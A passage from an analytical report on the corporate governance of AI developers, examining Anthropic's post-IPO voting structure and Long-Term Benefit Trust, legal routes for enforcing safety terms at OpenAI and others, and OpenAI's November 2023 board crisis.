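However, partners can also apply pressure by contract, as Microsoft could at OpenAI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the three-month delay made Anthropic miss such a target, it might lose some of that funding as well as the $4 billion in revenue.

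Class F is a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however much stock Anthropic issues later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the structure with those of Meta, Musk's companies and the New York Times. Zuckerberg's votes come from the Meta shares he owns, so he would lose control if he sold enough of them, whereas Anthropic's founders could sell most of their ordinary shares without losing any of the 50.1%.

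### Who chooses the seven directors

On October 7, 2026, shortly before the filing, loops listed the holders of Anthropic's board seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held the two seats that common stockholders filled, and Yasmin Razavi held the one that preferred stockholders filled. Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, held three of the trust's four seats, and the fourth was vacant. If the directors split evenly, the chief executive could break the tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

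Since the offering, Founder LLC's 50.1% has been enough to elect every director outside the trust's group. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote".

The trust would control Anthropic with four of the seven board seats, but thezvi describes one of the four as "trickier" than the others. The trust reportedly needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill that seat. If so, the trust freely chooses three directors, Founder LLC chooses three, and the trust and the committee have to agree on the seventh, so neither the trust nor the founders could be sure of a majority.

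Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, this exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee. The trust's formal control over the board therefore lets a founder sit on the committee that can refuse one of the trust's choices. She might be outvoted there, but the exemption, which is meant for companies with a strong controlling stockholder, still weakens the trust.

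Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, who both hold trust seats. Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies are used to holding back products until tests are complete. But unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's committee has no reported power to stop a release. If it supported the three-month delay, it would have to persuade the rest of the board, unless the board had delegated the decision to it.

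The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may have one. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Hastings held 9,410 shares through stock awards, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. A charitable fund he set up had also expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. To make the board financially independent too, the trustees would have to choose directors who owned little or no stock.

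### The founders' company

Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote. Protos notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Dario Amodei therefore has less power over stockholder votes than Zuckerberg has at Meta. He and his sister would need two of the other five founders on their side. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, contrasts this with SpaceX, whose own stock offering concentrated power in Musk. But Anthropic's seven founders built the company together and, according to the report, have stayed united since leaving OpenAI in 2020, so they are less likely than strangers to disagree over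 a model.

Founder LLC's operating agreement could oblige the members to vote for the mission, or it could release them from any duty to one another, as Delaware law allows. If it imposed a strict duty, a founder outvoted four to three could normally sue the other four, but someone harmed by a model could not. The agreement cannot waive any duties that Founder LLC owes Anthropic's other stockholders as a controlling stockholder, because those stockholders have not signed it.

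The seven members cannot tie if all of them vote. But if one leaves, the other six can split three to three, so the agreement has to say whether and how Founder LLC's share is then voted. Leaving it unvoted would defeat any proposal that needs a majority of all votes, since the other stockholders have only 49.9%. Contested director elections normally go to the candidate with the most votes, so an unvoted share could let Class A holders, including outside investors, elect a director they otherwise could not, provided Founder LLC attended the meeting and the vote was valid.

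### What it would take to remove the trust

Press reports in September 2026 put the threshold for removing the trust at 85% of all votes. If that threshold still applies and the Class F share's votes count toward it, Founder LLC would have 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the 49.9% held by the other stockholders.

The founders would supply some of those votes themselves. Financial Express reports that each of them holds about 1.6% of Anthropic's total voting power through personal Class A stock, or 11.2% altogether. If all seven wanted to remove the trust, they would start with 61.3% and need another 23.7 points, which is about 61% of the 38.7% held by outsiders.

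If the founders split four to three, the four would control the Class F share but bring only their own 6.4% of the personal votes, and the other three could cast 4.8% against removal. The four would then need about 74% of the outside vote, which makes removal difficult but possible, especially if the trustees had just cost investors $4 billion.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 75%, Founder LLC would need only half of the other stockholders' votes, and at two-thirds it would need a third. Investors should check the figure in the final terms before assuming the trust is permanent or easy to remove.

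It also matters which classes of stock count. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This suggests that Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters, may carry votes on this one. He adds that employees hold Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. To illustrate, if these votes made up half of the total outside Founder LLC, the founders and employees would together have 75% and would need only about 40% of the Class A votes. The founders own about 22% of Class A, so they and the employees would need fewer than a quarter of the remaining Class A votes.

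Outside investors cannot reach 85% if Founder LLC opposes them, because they have at most 49.9%. Even if only Class A stock counted, the founders' 22% would exceed the 15% needed to block a removal. The 2023 override was a safeguard for investors, but after the offering they probably cannot use it without the founders, whereas the founders can use it with enough support from investors or employees. Trustees are therefore better protected when they resist outside investors than when they resist the founders.

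### How the trustees could obtain a delay

The trustees have no reported power to veto a release. A summary in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But loops interprets the trust's right to advance notice as a chance to act through its directors, which fits the known terms better. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

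If Anthropic's safety staff ask for the three-month delay and Dario Amodei decides to release the model on schedule, the trustees first have to find out. Their right to advance notice covers the transfer of a capable model, but giving customers access to a model that stays on Anthropic's computers may not count as a transfer. They could ask for the safety report, but they would need to know there was a reason to ask.

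The trustees could then urge the directors they elected to vote for the delay. They could not order them to, because directors have to use their own judgment, but the PBC statute would protect directors who agreed. If all four trust seats are filled and those directors vote for the delay while the other three vote to release, the delay passes four to three. If one of the four seats is empty, as it was in October 2026, the vote would tie three to three. Under the charter in force then, Amodei would break the tie and the release would go ahead.

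If the trust's own directors side with Amodei, the trustees can remove them, but they would have to recruit replacements quickly, perhaps in the few weeks before the launch. If the nominating committee must agree to one of the four directors, the trustees can be sure of filling only three seats with people who favour the delay. Removing the fourth director without an agreed successor would produce another tie. Unless Anthropic dropped the tie-break rule when it went public, the trustees could not guarantee the delay even if all five of them, and every director they chose without the committee's agreement, wanted it.

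A determined trust would still be hard to ignore. A listed company has to disclose within four business days that a director has left, so removing several directors over safety would quickly become public. Customers, employees and the attorneys for anyone the model later harmed would want to know why. Amodei might well prefer a three-month delay to that scrutiny. But the trust has this power only if its trustees are willing to start a public fight with the company.

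Trustees who replaced the board to force a delay would also have to avoid breaching the limited duties of a controlling stockholder. But Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to the Straits Times. A court would probably be reluctant to help an investor who bought stock after reading that warning.

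### What the trustees have done

Most of what the public knows about the trustees' record concerns appointments. loops credits the trust with electing Hastings and Narasimhan, and infers by elimination that it also elected Liddell. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, former head of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

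The trustees are accomplished, and several have run or overseen large organisations. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But thezvi thinks the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the known appointments partly support this view. A former central banker can tell whether managers are avoiding a question, but he would probably need help from someone who understands the tests to judge whether a model's safeguards have failed. Anthropic would employ many of the people best able to help.

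The vacant seat is harder to excuse. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. Five months later the trust had not replaced him. During that time it had only three of the board's six directors, and the chief executive had the tie-breaking vote. The trust was created to hold a majority, but it lacked one while Anthropic prepared the largest ownership change in its history. The trustees may have been looking for the right person or waiting for the terms of the new structure, but either way they gave up the majority that made the trust important.

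The trust may also have influenced decisions in private. Trustees who can remove directors may get more careful answers from managers than ordinary advisers would. That influence would be valuable, but when a trust rarely acts, outsiders cannot tell whether it has little need to or makes little effort.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

The first argument for Founder LLC is that it protects directors from investor pressure. Anthropic now has public stockholders, some of whom will want higher earnings each quarter and could try to replace directors who delay a profitable model. The Class F share prevents this, so the founders could accept the three-month delay without fear of losing their seats. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that the structure could also make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult.

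That protection is useful only when the founders favour caution. If Dario Amodei wants to release a model and the safety staff do not, the founders' judgment needs checking, and their 50.1% makes that harder. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that founder control may shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also that it concentrates authority over safety in a small group. This concentration seems more important for release decisions, because Anthropic's managers make them before any stockholder can vote.

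The founders also have large financial stakes in the company, though the Class F share itself pays nothing. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, and together these make up all 23.6 million existing shares that Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports as sold. At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million before costs and kept stock worth nearly $20 billion. The Straits Times reports that they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion in stock.

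The three-month delay would cost each founder relatively little. Each owns about 1.3% of Anthropic, counting all the shares it may have to issue. If the company's value fell by the full $4 billion, each would lose about $53 million, or roughly a quarter of 1% of their stock. The company's value might fall further, but someone who has already pledged most of a $20 billion fortune to charity is unlikely to risk a disaster for $53 million. Anthropic could also afford the delay because it raised about $79 billion in the offering, though it has large bills to pay, including more than $70 billion in computing commitments over the following year.

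The founders' beliefs are probably a greater obstacle to delay than their wealth. If Anthropic can influence the industry's safety only by remaining a leader, then a delay that lets a rival overtake it also harms safety. Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. However, thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, apart from accepting outside evaluators. The founders might accept a three-month delay to one model, since that is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing the whole company, but it would still be an exception to a strategy they designed.

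The trust was supposed to bring in people who were less committed to that strategy. It freely chooses at least three of the seven directors, and investors probably cannot abolish it without the founders' help. It is also more independent than OpenAI's Foundation, which owns stock in the company and shares most of its directors. But OpenAI's committee has a more useful power, because it can stop a release without replacing anyone. Anthropic could give its trustees the same ability by amending its charter to require their consent before it releases a model that safety staff have objected to. If the board proposed the amendment and it needed only a simple majority, the founders could approve it with their own 50.1%.

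The trust would be a much sounder check, even without a veto, if the trustees could fill all four of their seats without anyone's consent and if a tie on a safety question required the company to wait. Under the terms reported so far, the founders would have the advantage in a close dispute, both on the board and in a vote on the trust.

### After the founders leave

Founder LLC's special vote reportedly ends when fewer than three founders remain. Until then, it keeps its full weight even as the number of founders falls. If three are left, two of them can direct 50.1% of the vote, although their combined personal stake might be small. Seven founders check one another better than three do, so the arrangement is weakest when only three remain.

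According to thezvi, the Class E stock expires once the Class F share is gone. Class A holders will then elect the directors outside the trust's group, and could fill those seats with people who put returns first. But KSL reports that the board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so stockholders can replace only about a third of it each year. Many American companies have abandoned this system because it makes directors less responsive to investors. That appeals to Anthropic because it slows down anyone who tries to take over the board by buying stock.

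A staggered board could also slow the trust. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors of such a board only for cause, such as misconduct, and supporting a risky release is unlikely to qualify. The charter can override this rule, and Anthropic's filing describes the trust as generally able to remove the directors it elects. If the trust loses that power when the board changes, the trustees could have to wait up to three years to replace a director over a disputed launch.

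The trust would be much safer from removal at that stage. If the threshold were still 85% and only Class A stock voted, holders of just over 15% could prevent its removal, and the founders would no longer have a 50.1% block to use against it. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock passing to someone who isn't bound by the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, with the usual freedom to balance them against profit.

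The trustees would thus gain most of their independence after the founders had gone. According to thezvi, that should be well after Anthropic expects AI to have begun improving itself beyond human control or understanding. On that timetable, the founders would still hold their 50.1% when the company made its most dangerous release decisions.

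## Who can enforce the terms and who can change them

A term in a charter, trust or operating agreement restrains the people in control only if someone has standing to sue them and is willing to do so. The term must also still be in force when they sue, and the owners can usually vote to change it. Suppose the hypothetical developer's managers breach such a term by refusing the three-month delay and scheduling the launch.

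### The parties to an operating agreement

If the developer is an LLC, its members can sue over a breach of the operating agreement. The nonprofit parent could ask a court to forbid the launch, but it would have to prove what the agreement required and that the manager was about to ignore it. The outside investors could also sue, but they have a financial reason not to, since they stand to share $4 billion if nobody does.

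Founders can let other people enforce the terms. Delaware's LLC Act allows an operating agreement to give rights to people who are not parties to it, so the agreement could let a university laboratory or the head of safety enforce the clause on releases. This would strengthen most of the invented clauses without changing anyone's duties, although the laboratory would need money for lawyers and a right to be told about the launch in time to act.

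Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has less promising enforcers. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. So if the trustees neglected the mission, the people entitled to complain would be the managers they oversee and investors who might welcome the neglect.

### Stockholders

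In a corporation, the claim that directors harmed the company belongs to the company. A stockholder can bring it only derivatively, meaning on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The stockholder must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision, and must either ask the board to sue or show that the directors could not consider the request impartially. The second requirement ends many cases. If a stockholder challenges a product launch and five of the developer's seven directors have no personal stake in it, they can refuse to sue, and the business judgment rule will usually protect their refusal.

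Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against other interests only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. The older version, *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits. Since the 2020 amendments the threshold has applied to every type of action, so a small stockholder cannot avoid it by calling the claim personal.

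In May 2026 CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gave OpenAI's value as $852 billion. A shareholder in a private company needs a 2% stake to sue alone, which at that value costs about $17 billion, so very few holders other than the Foundation and Microsoft could do so. If OpenAI were listed, about $2 million of stock would be enough. Anthropic is already listed, and at its offering price of $83 a share, a plaintiff would have needed roughly 24,100 shares.

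A listing therefore widens the group able to sue from a few giant investors to thousands of funds and wealthy individuals. Most of them bought the stock for its returns, and section 367 lets them sue whether they think the directors gave safety too much weight or too little. An advocacy group could, however, find supporters willing to hold $2 million of stock between them. To sue derivatively, they would have to buy it before the disputed decision.

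Even then, they would have to overcome the statute's strong protection for balancing decisions. They usually could not get damages, so the best they could realistically hope for would be an order to reconsider the launch properly.

A stockholder suing over OpenAI's mission-only rule might not have to meet the ownership threshold in Section 367. That section covers suits to enforce the balancing duty, but this stockholder would be objecting that the directors balanced profit against safety when the charter prohibited it. On that reading, owning one share would be enough to sue. OpenAI could reply that the rule is just how its charter applies the balancing duty to safety. The stockholder's reading seems to fit the wording better, but the question appears to be untested.

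### Directors of the nonprofit

If OpenAI Group ignored the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the OpenAI Foundation would be the natural plaintiff, since it is a party to the contract that gives the committee its power. But the Foundation's board would have to decide to sue, and most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

A director can sometimes act alone. California's section 5233 lets a charity's director sue over self-dealing if the attorney general joins the case. OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing that section 5223 lets a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove another director. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, would be the most likely to use these rights.

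Neither right fits a disputed release very well. Section 5233 covers transactions between the charity itself and a business in which a director has a material financial interest. Choosing a release date is not a transaction, and the Cerebras contract would probably fall outside the section if OpenAI Group signed it instead of the Foundation. Directors also lose these rights when they leave, so a board can eliminate a possible plaintiff by removing a troublesome director. The judge dismissed a self-dealing claim by Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis, both former OpenAI directors, because neither still held a position that the statute lists.

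### The attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger rights. He supervises charities that do business or hold assets in California, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. He does not need to own stock or show a loss. Delaware's attorney general also supervises the Foundation because it is a Delaware nonprofit.

The California Attorney General can also enforce the memorandum he signed before OpenAI's restructuring. Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI must give him the SSC's contract and any material amendment to it. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. He must receive 21 days' notice of certain major changes, and the period starts only once the notice contains all the material facts. When he receives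 such a notice, he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

The memorandum sets no penalty for breach, so Bonta would have to persuade a judge to order compliance. Because the memorandum is with the Foundation, not OpenAI Group, an order would most naturally require the Foundation to use its votes and contract rights to make the company comply. Bonta also agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had told him everything material, so he would have a separate argument if OpenAI had withheld material information.

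He would find it hardest to prove what the directors considered when they approved a launch. That may help explain why he based his November 2026 lawsuit on unfair competition and public nuisance law, where he can rely on what OpenAI did. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, gives him another concrete standard. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under that law if it fails to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework. However, OpenAI writes the framework and can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

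An attorney general also has other work and may have political reasons to leave a large employer alone. In California, a private person can ask for relator status, which is permission to sue in the attorney general's place. Musk and Zilis asked for it and had received no answer by March 2025.

### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most serious attempt so far to make an AI developer keep to its founding mission. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, left its board in 2018, and sued in August 2024. By November, he and his fellow plaintiffs had 26 claims, some under competition law, against OpenAI, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Microsoft and others. The central claim was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given the money for a particular charitable purpose, and that OpenAI had betrayed that purpose by becoming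 a closed, profit-seeking business.

The plaintiffs first asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop the conversion to a for-profit during the case. She refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk had no gift agreement, only emails. In one from September 2017, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the other founders committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The judge called it a "toss-up" whether Musk was likely to prove a trust, which was not enough for an injunction. But she accepted that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would do irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial. In May 2025 she dismissed the fiduciary claims Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked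 standing.

Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings then let a revised restructuring go ahead. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. Musk's private lawsuit continued because the attorneys general's agreement not to object did not settle a donor's own claims.

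*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), issued in January 2026, is the most important ruling for future cases. Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the California Supreme Court had allowed a charity's trustees to sue, partly because the attorney general cannot watch every charity. Later authorities extended that right to the person who created the trust, and she held that Musk qualified if a trust existed, even though his money had reached OpenAI through donor-advised funds and another charity. OpenAI's status as a Delaware nonprofit did not change the result, because it had its main office and activities in California.

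The judge left for trial the question of whether a trust existed. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, meaning it would share its technology publicly. He also had private notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that if OpenAI professed its commitment to the nonprofit and became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie." The judge also let a claim go forward that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties.

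Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In January he had sought more than $100 billion from the nonprofit for himself. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), he instead asked the court to return all improper gains to the charity, remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, and unwind the restructuring. He also wanted the court to keep authority over any product release that implicated OpenAI's founding commitments. OpenAI objected that he was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. He then dropped his fraud claims to narrow the case (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

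After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors answered questions only about timing. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

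### What the case settled

Gonzalez Rogers gave a reasoned ruling in the case that a donor can enforce a charitable trust against an AI developer's nonprofit parent. Other judges do not have to follow it, and an appeals court could reject it, but a donor with better documents than Musk's could rely on it. She drew on an earlier case in which a donor endowed a professorship at one University of California campus. The gift agreement set conditions and required the money to go to another campus if the first failed to meet them. A donor to the hypothetical developer's parent could similarly give $50 million on condition that the developer releases no model without the release panel's consent, and name another charity to receive the money if the developer breaks that condition.

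The court did not decide whether OpenAI held Musk's gifts in trust, whether its restructurings breached that trust, or whether a judge may supervise product releases to protect a mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the defence argued at trial that the donations had not been specific enough to create a trust.

The conditions Musk claimed also show the limits of relying on donors. Neither requires a developer to delay a dangerous model, and an open-source condition might require it to publish one. Donors enforce the purposes they had in mind, which may not include safety as the developer's staff understand it.

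The time limit for suing is probably the biggest obstacle to enforcing a mission this way. OpenAI changed in steps, forming a capped-profit partnership in 2019, making larger deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, and creating a PBC in 2025. Musk argued that he could not have recognised the full change until 2023, but the jury did not accept that he had sued in time. A donor may therefore have too little evidence if he sues at the first doubtful step, and be too late if he waits until the evidence of betrayal is overwhelming. A new breach, such as a 2027 decision that broke the mission-only rule, would raise a new timing question, but a donor from 2016 would struggle to argue that his gift depended on a rule written in 2025.

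### Employees and the public

Employees who own stock can sue as stockholders if they meet the same conditions as everyone else. Their other claims mostly concern their own treatment. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers, so a head of safety dismissed for such a report might win an injunction against the retaliation, but that would not stop the launch. The report might still give Bonta or a director the evidence for a stronger claim.

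Members of the public can sue if a model injures them, but they generally cannot enforce a charity's mission or a PBC's balancing duty. Courts have long worried that charities would face constant lawsuits if anyone who disliked a decision could bring one. That worry is reasonable, but the restriction means that most of the people an AI safety mission should protect must rely on someone else being willing to sue.

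### How the owners can change the terms

The people who agreed to a term can often remove it before anyone enforces it. Delaware supplies these default votes, which the founders can alter:

| Change | Default vote |
|---|---|
| Amend an LLC's operating agreement | All the members |
| Merge or convert an LLC | Members with more than half of the interest in profits |
| Amend a corporation's charter | The board, then a majority of the outstanding voting stock, plus a majority of any class whose special rights the change would harm |
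| Merge a corporation or convert it into another form | The board, then a majority of the outstanding voting stock |

If an operating agreement requires everyone's consent to an amendment but does not mention mergers, members with just over half of the profits could merge the developer into a new LLC whose agreement has no safety clause. Careful founders would therefore apply the same vote to amendments, mergers and conversions. They could also require the consent of a non-member, such as the university laboratory, so that the parent and the investors could not agree between themselves to drop the clause.

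A corporation's charter can require a larger vote than the law does, and stockholders then need that larger vote to remove the requirement. Class votes protect the special rights of a class, such as the LTBT's right to elect directors. They don't necessarily protect a general safety promise, because it may not be a right of any particular class.

OpenAI's mission-only rule may have a gap of this kind. The memorandum requires the Foundation to approve any change to the part of OpenAI Group's charter that states the mission, but it does not specify whether the rule is in that part. If the rule is elsewhere, the board and stockholders might be able to delete it without the Foundation's separate approval. The Foundation could still respond by replacing the directors. Deleting the rule would also break OpenAI's promise to Bonta, who could go to court. However, this change is not clearly among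 those that require 21 days' notice, so he might learn of it only after it took effect.

The SSC's contract is easier to weaken because it is only between OpenAI Group and the Foundation, whose boards have mostly the same members. The two parties must notify Bonta before making a material change to the committee's authority, but they do not need his permission. The Foundation could also decline to enforce the contract for a particular launch, which would require no amendment and might never become public.

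### Dropping PBC status

When Delaware created PBCs in 2013, it made the status hard to adopt and hard to leave. A PBC needed a two-thirds vote to become an ordinary corporation. Delaware also gave appraisal rights to stockholders who had opposed becoming a PBC, but not to those who had opposed giving up the status. Appraisal rights let stockholders have a court value their shares and make the company pay them in cash.

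The 2020 amendments removed the special votes, so a PBC can now drop its PBC status by an ordinary charter amendment. Suppose the hypothetical developer's parent holds 26% of the votes and has no veto under the charter. If the board proposed the change, investors with 51% could approve it over the parent's objection. Under the old rule, the parent and a few allies could have blocked it. At Anthropic, Founder LLC's 50.1% would be enough under the default rule, but the board would first have to propose the change, and the trust's directors could refuse to do so.

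The one remaining special rule, in the current section 363, bars a nonprofit without stock, such as the Foundation, from merging with a PBC. OpenAI therefore could not merge the Foundation into the company, but the rule does not prevent the Foundation from giving up its controlling stock.

Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how little attention the loss of PBC status can attract. He started it as a PBC in March 2023. The public learned that this had changed in August 2025, when CNBC reported from state records that xAI had ended its PBC status by May 2024. xAI was a Nevada company, so Nevada's rules, not Delaware's, applied to the change. In November 2024, about six months after the reported change, Musk's motion against OpenAI still described xAI as a PBC he had started to further his commitment to open-source AI. No outside body like OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust appears to have had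 the power to refuse the change.

### What a court could order

Courts find it easier to undo a share issue than to keep a model off the market. If OpenAI Group issued stock without the Foundation's approval, and that new class could vote on directors, a judge could check the issue against the charter and cancel the shares. Chandler did something similar when he undid craigslist's share offer. The judge would not have to form an opinion about AI or supervise the company afterward.

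A judge who had to decide whether the mission required a three-month delay would need to assess the tests, the safeguards and perhaps the benefits of an early release. If the managers then changed the model, the parties would be back in court. OpenAI described Musk's proposal for continuing supervision as "not remotely administrable". OpenAI had an obvious interest in defeating the proposal, but its objection is still good, because a judge has no special ability to choose a safe release date.

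The objection is much weaker if the charter forbids a release without the panel's written consent, because the dispute then looks much more like one about an unauthorised share issue. Founders who want courts to protect safety should therefore give them a procedure to enforce and leave the technical judgment to someone else.

A court may also rule too late. Musk asked for his injunction on November 29, 2024, and the judge ruled 95 days later, which is longer than the delay the developer's safety staff want. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but the plaintiff must present strong evidence at once. The judge can also require the plaintiff to put up security in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. A one-month order could cost the developer about $1.3 billion, and although the judge may set the security much lower, few donors or employees could risk even a small fraction of that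 amount.

A court order is less useful after a model has launched. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded or reverse harm already done. Share issues also become harder to undo. OpenAI argued that unwinding its 2025 restructuring would disrupt the affairs of many people who had relied on it. A court would be even more reluctant to cancel stock that the public had been trading for a year.

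### Terms that outsiders cannot read

A plaintiff has to identify the term the company broke, which is difficult when the term is secret. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain, which did not know what approval rights the SSC had in practice, asked OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording on those rights and the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. If OpenAI released a model over the committee's objection, Bonta could check the launch against his copy of the contract. A donor or journalist would not know whether the contract covered the launch, and probably would not know that the committee had objected.

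Stockholders can find out somewhat more, because Delaware law lets them inspect board minutes and certain governance agreements if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. But the company can demand confidentiality, and if managers never took a safety report to the board, the minutes may not mention it. Members of an LLC may have even less access, because their operating agreement can restrict their right to information.

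A company's secrecy does not reliably give plaintiffs more time to sue. Musk complained that OpenAI's announcements were too sparse to reveal how much it had moved out of the nonprofit, but he still lost because he sued too late. A company can therefore disclose enough to start the limitations period while withholding the details a plaintiff needs to win. Founders who want outsiders to enforce a safety term should publish its exact wording, and each decision to waive it, before the release.

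## Whether the people in control resist commercial pressure

A safety term that withstands every lawsuit and amendment can still fail, because the people with the power to enforce it may back down when doing so becomes expensive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its greatest power by dismissing the chief executive, then reversed the decision within five days.

### November 2023

In early November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, worked elsewhere and held no equity in OpenAI. The directors elected and removed one another, so neither investors nor employees could vote them out. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. Brockman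 resigned from the company the same day.

According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), Microsoft learned only moments beforehand that OpenAI's board was firing Sam Altman. It publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI and privately pressed the board to take Altman back, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission." The answer was startling but legally defensible, because the investors had agreed in writing that the mission came before profit.

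On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The signers included Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday. On November 22 the board announced that Altman would return and that every remaining director except D'Angelo would leave.

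There is little evidence that the episode was a fight over safety, though people often describe it that way. OpenAI (2023) said at the time that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the board to do its job. The law firm WilmerHale later interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In a summary of the firm's findings, OpenAI reported that the decision resulted from a loss of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. A committee of the new board commissioned the review, and that board had reason to welcome this finding because it was keeping Altman. But WilmerHale also found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its authority, which a review designed to favor Altman would probably have left out.

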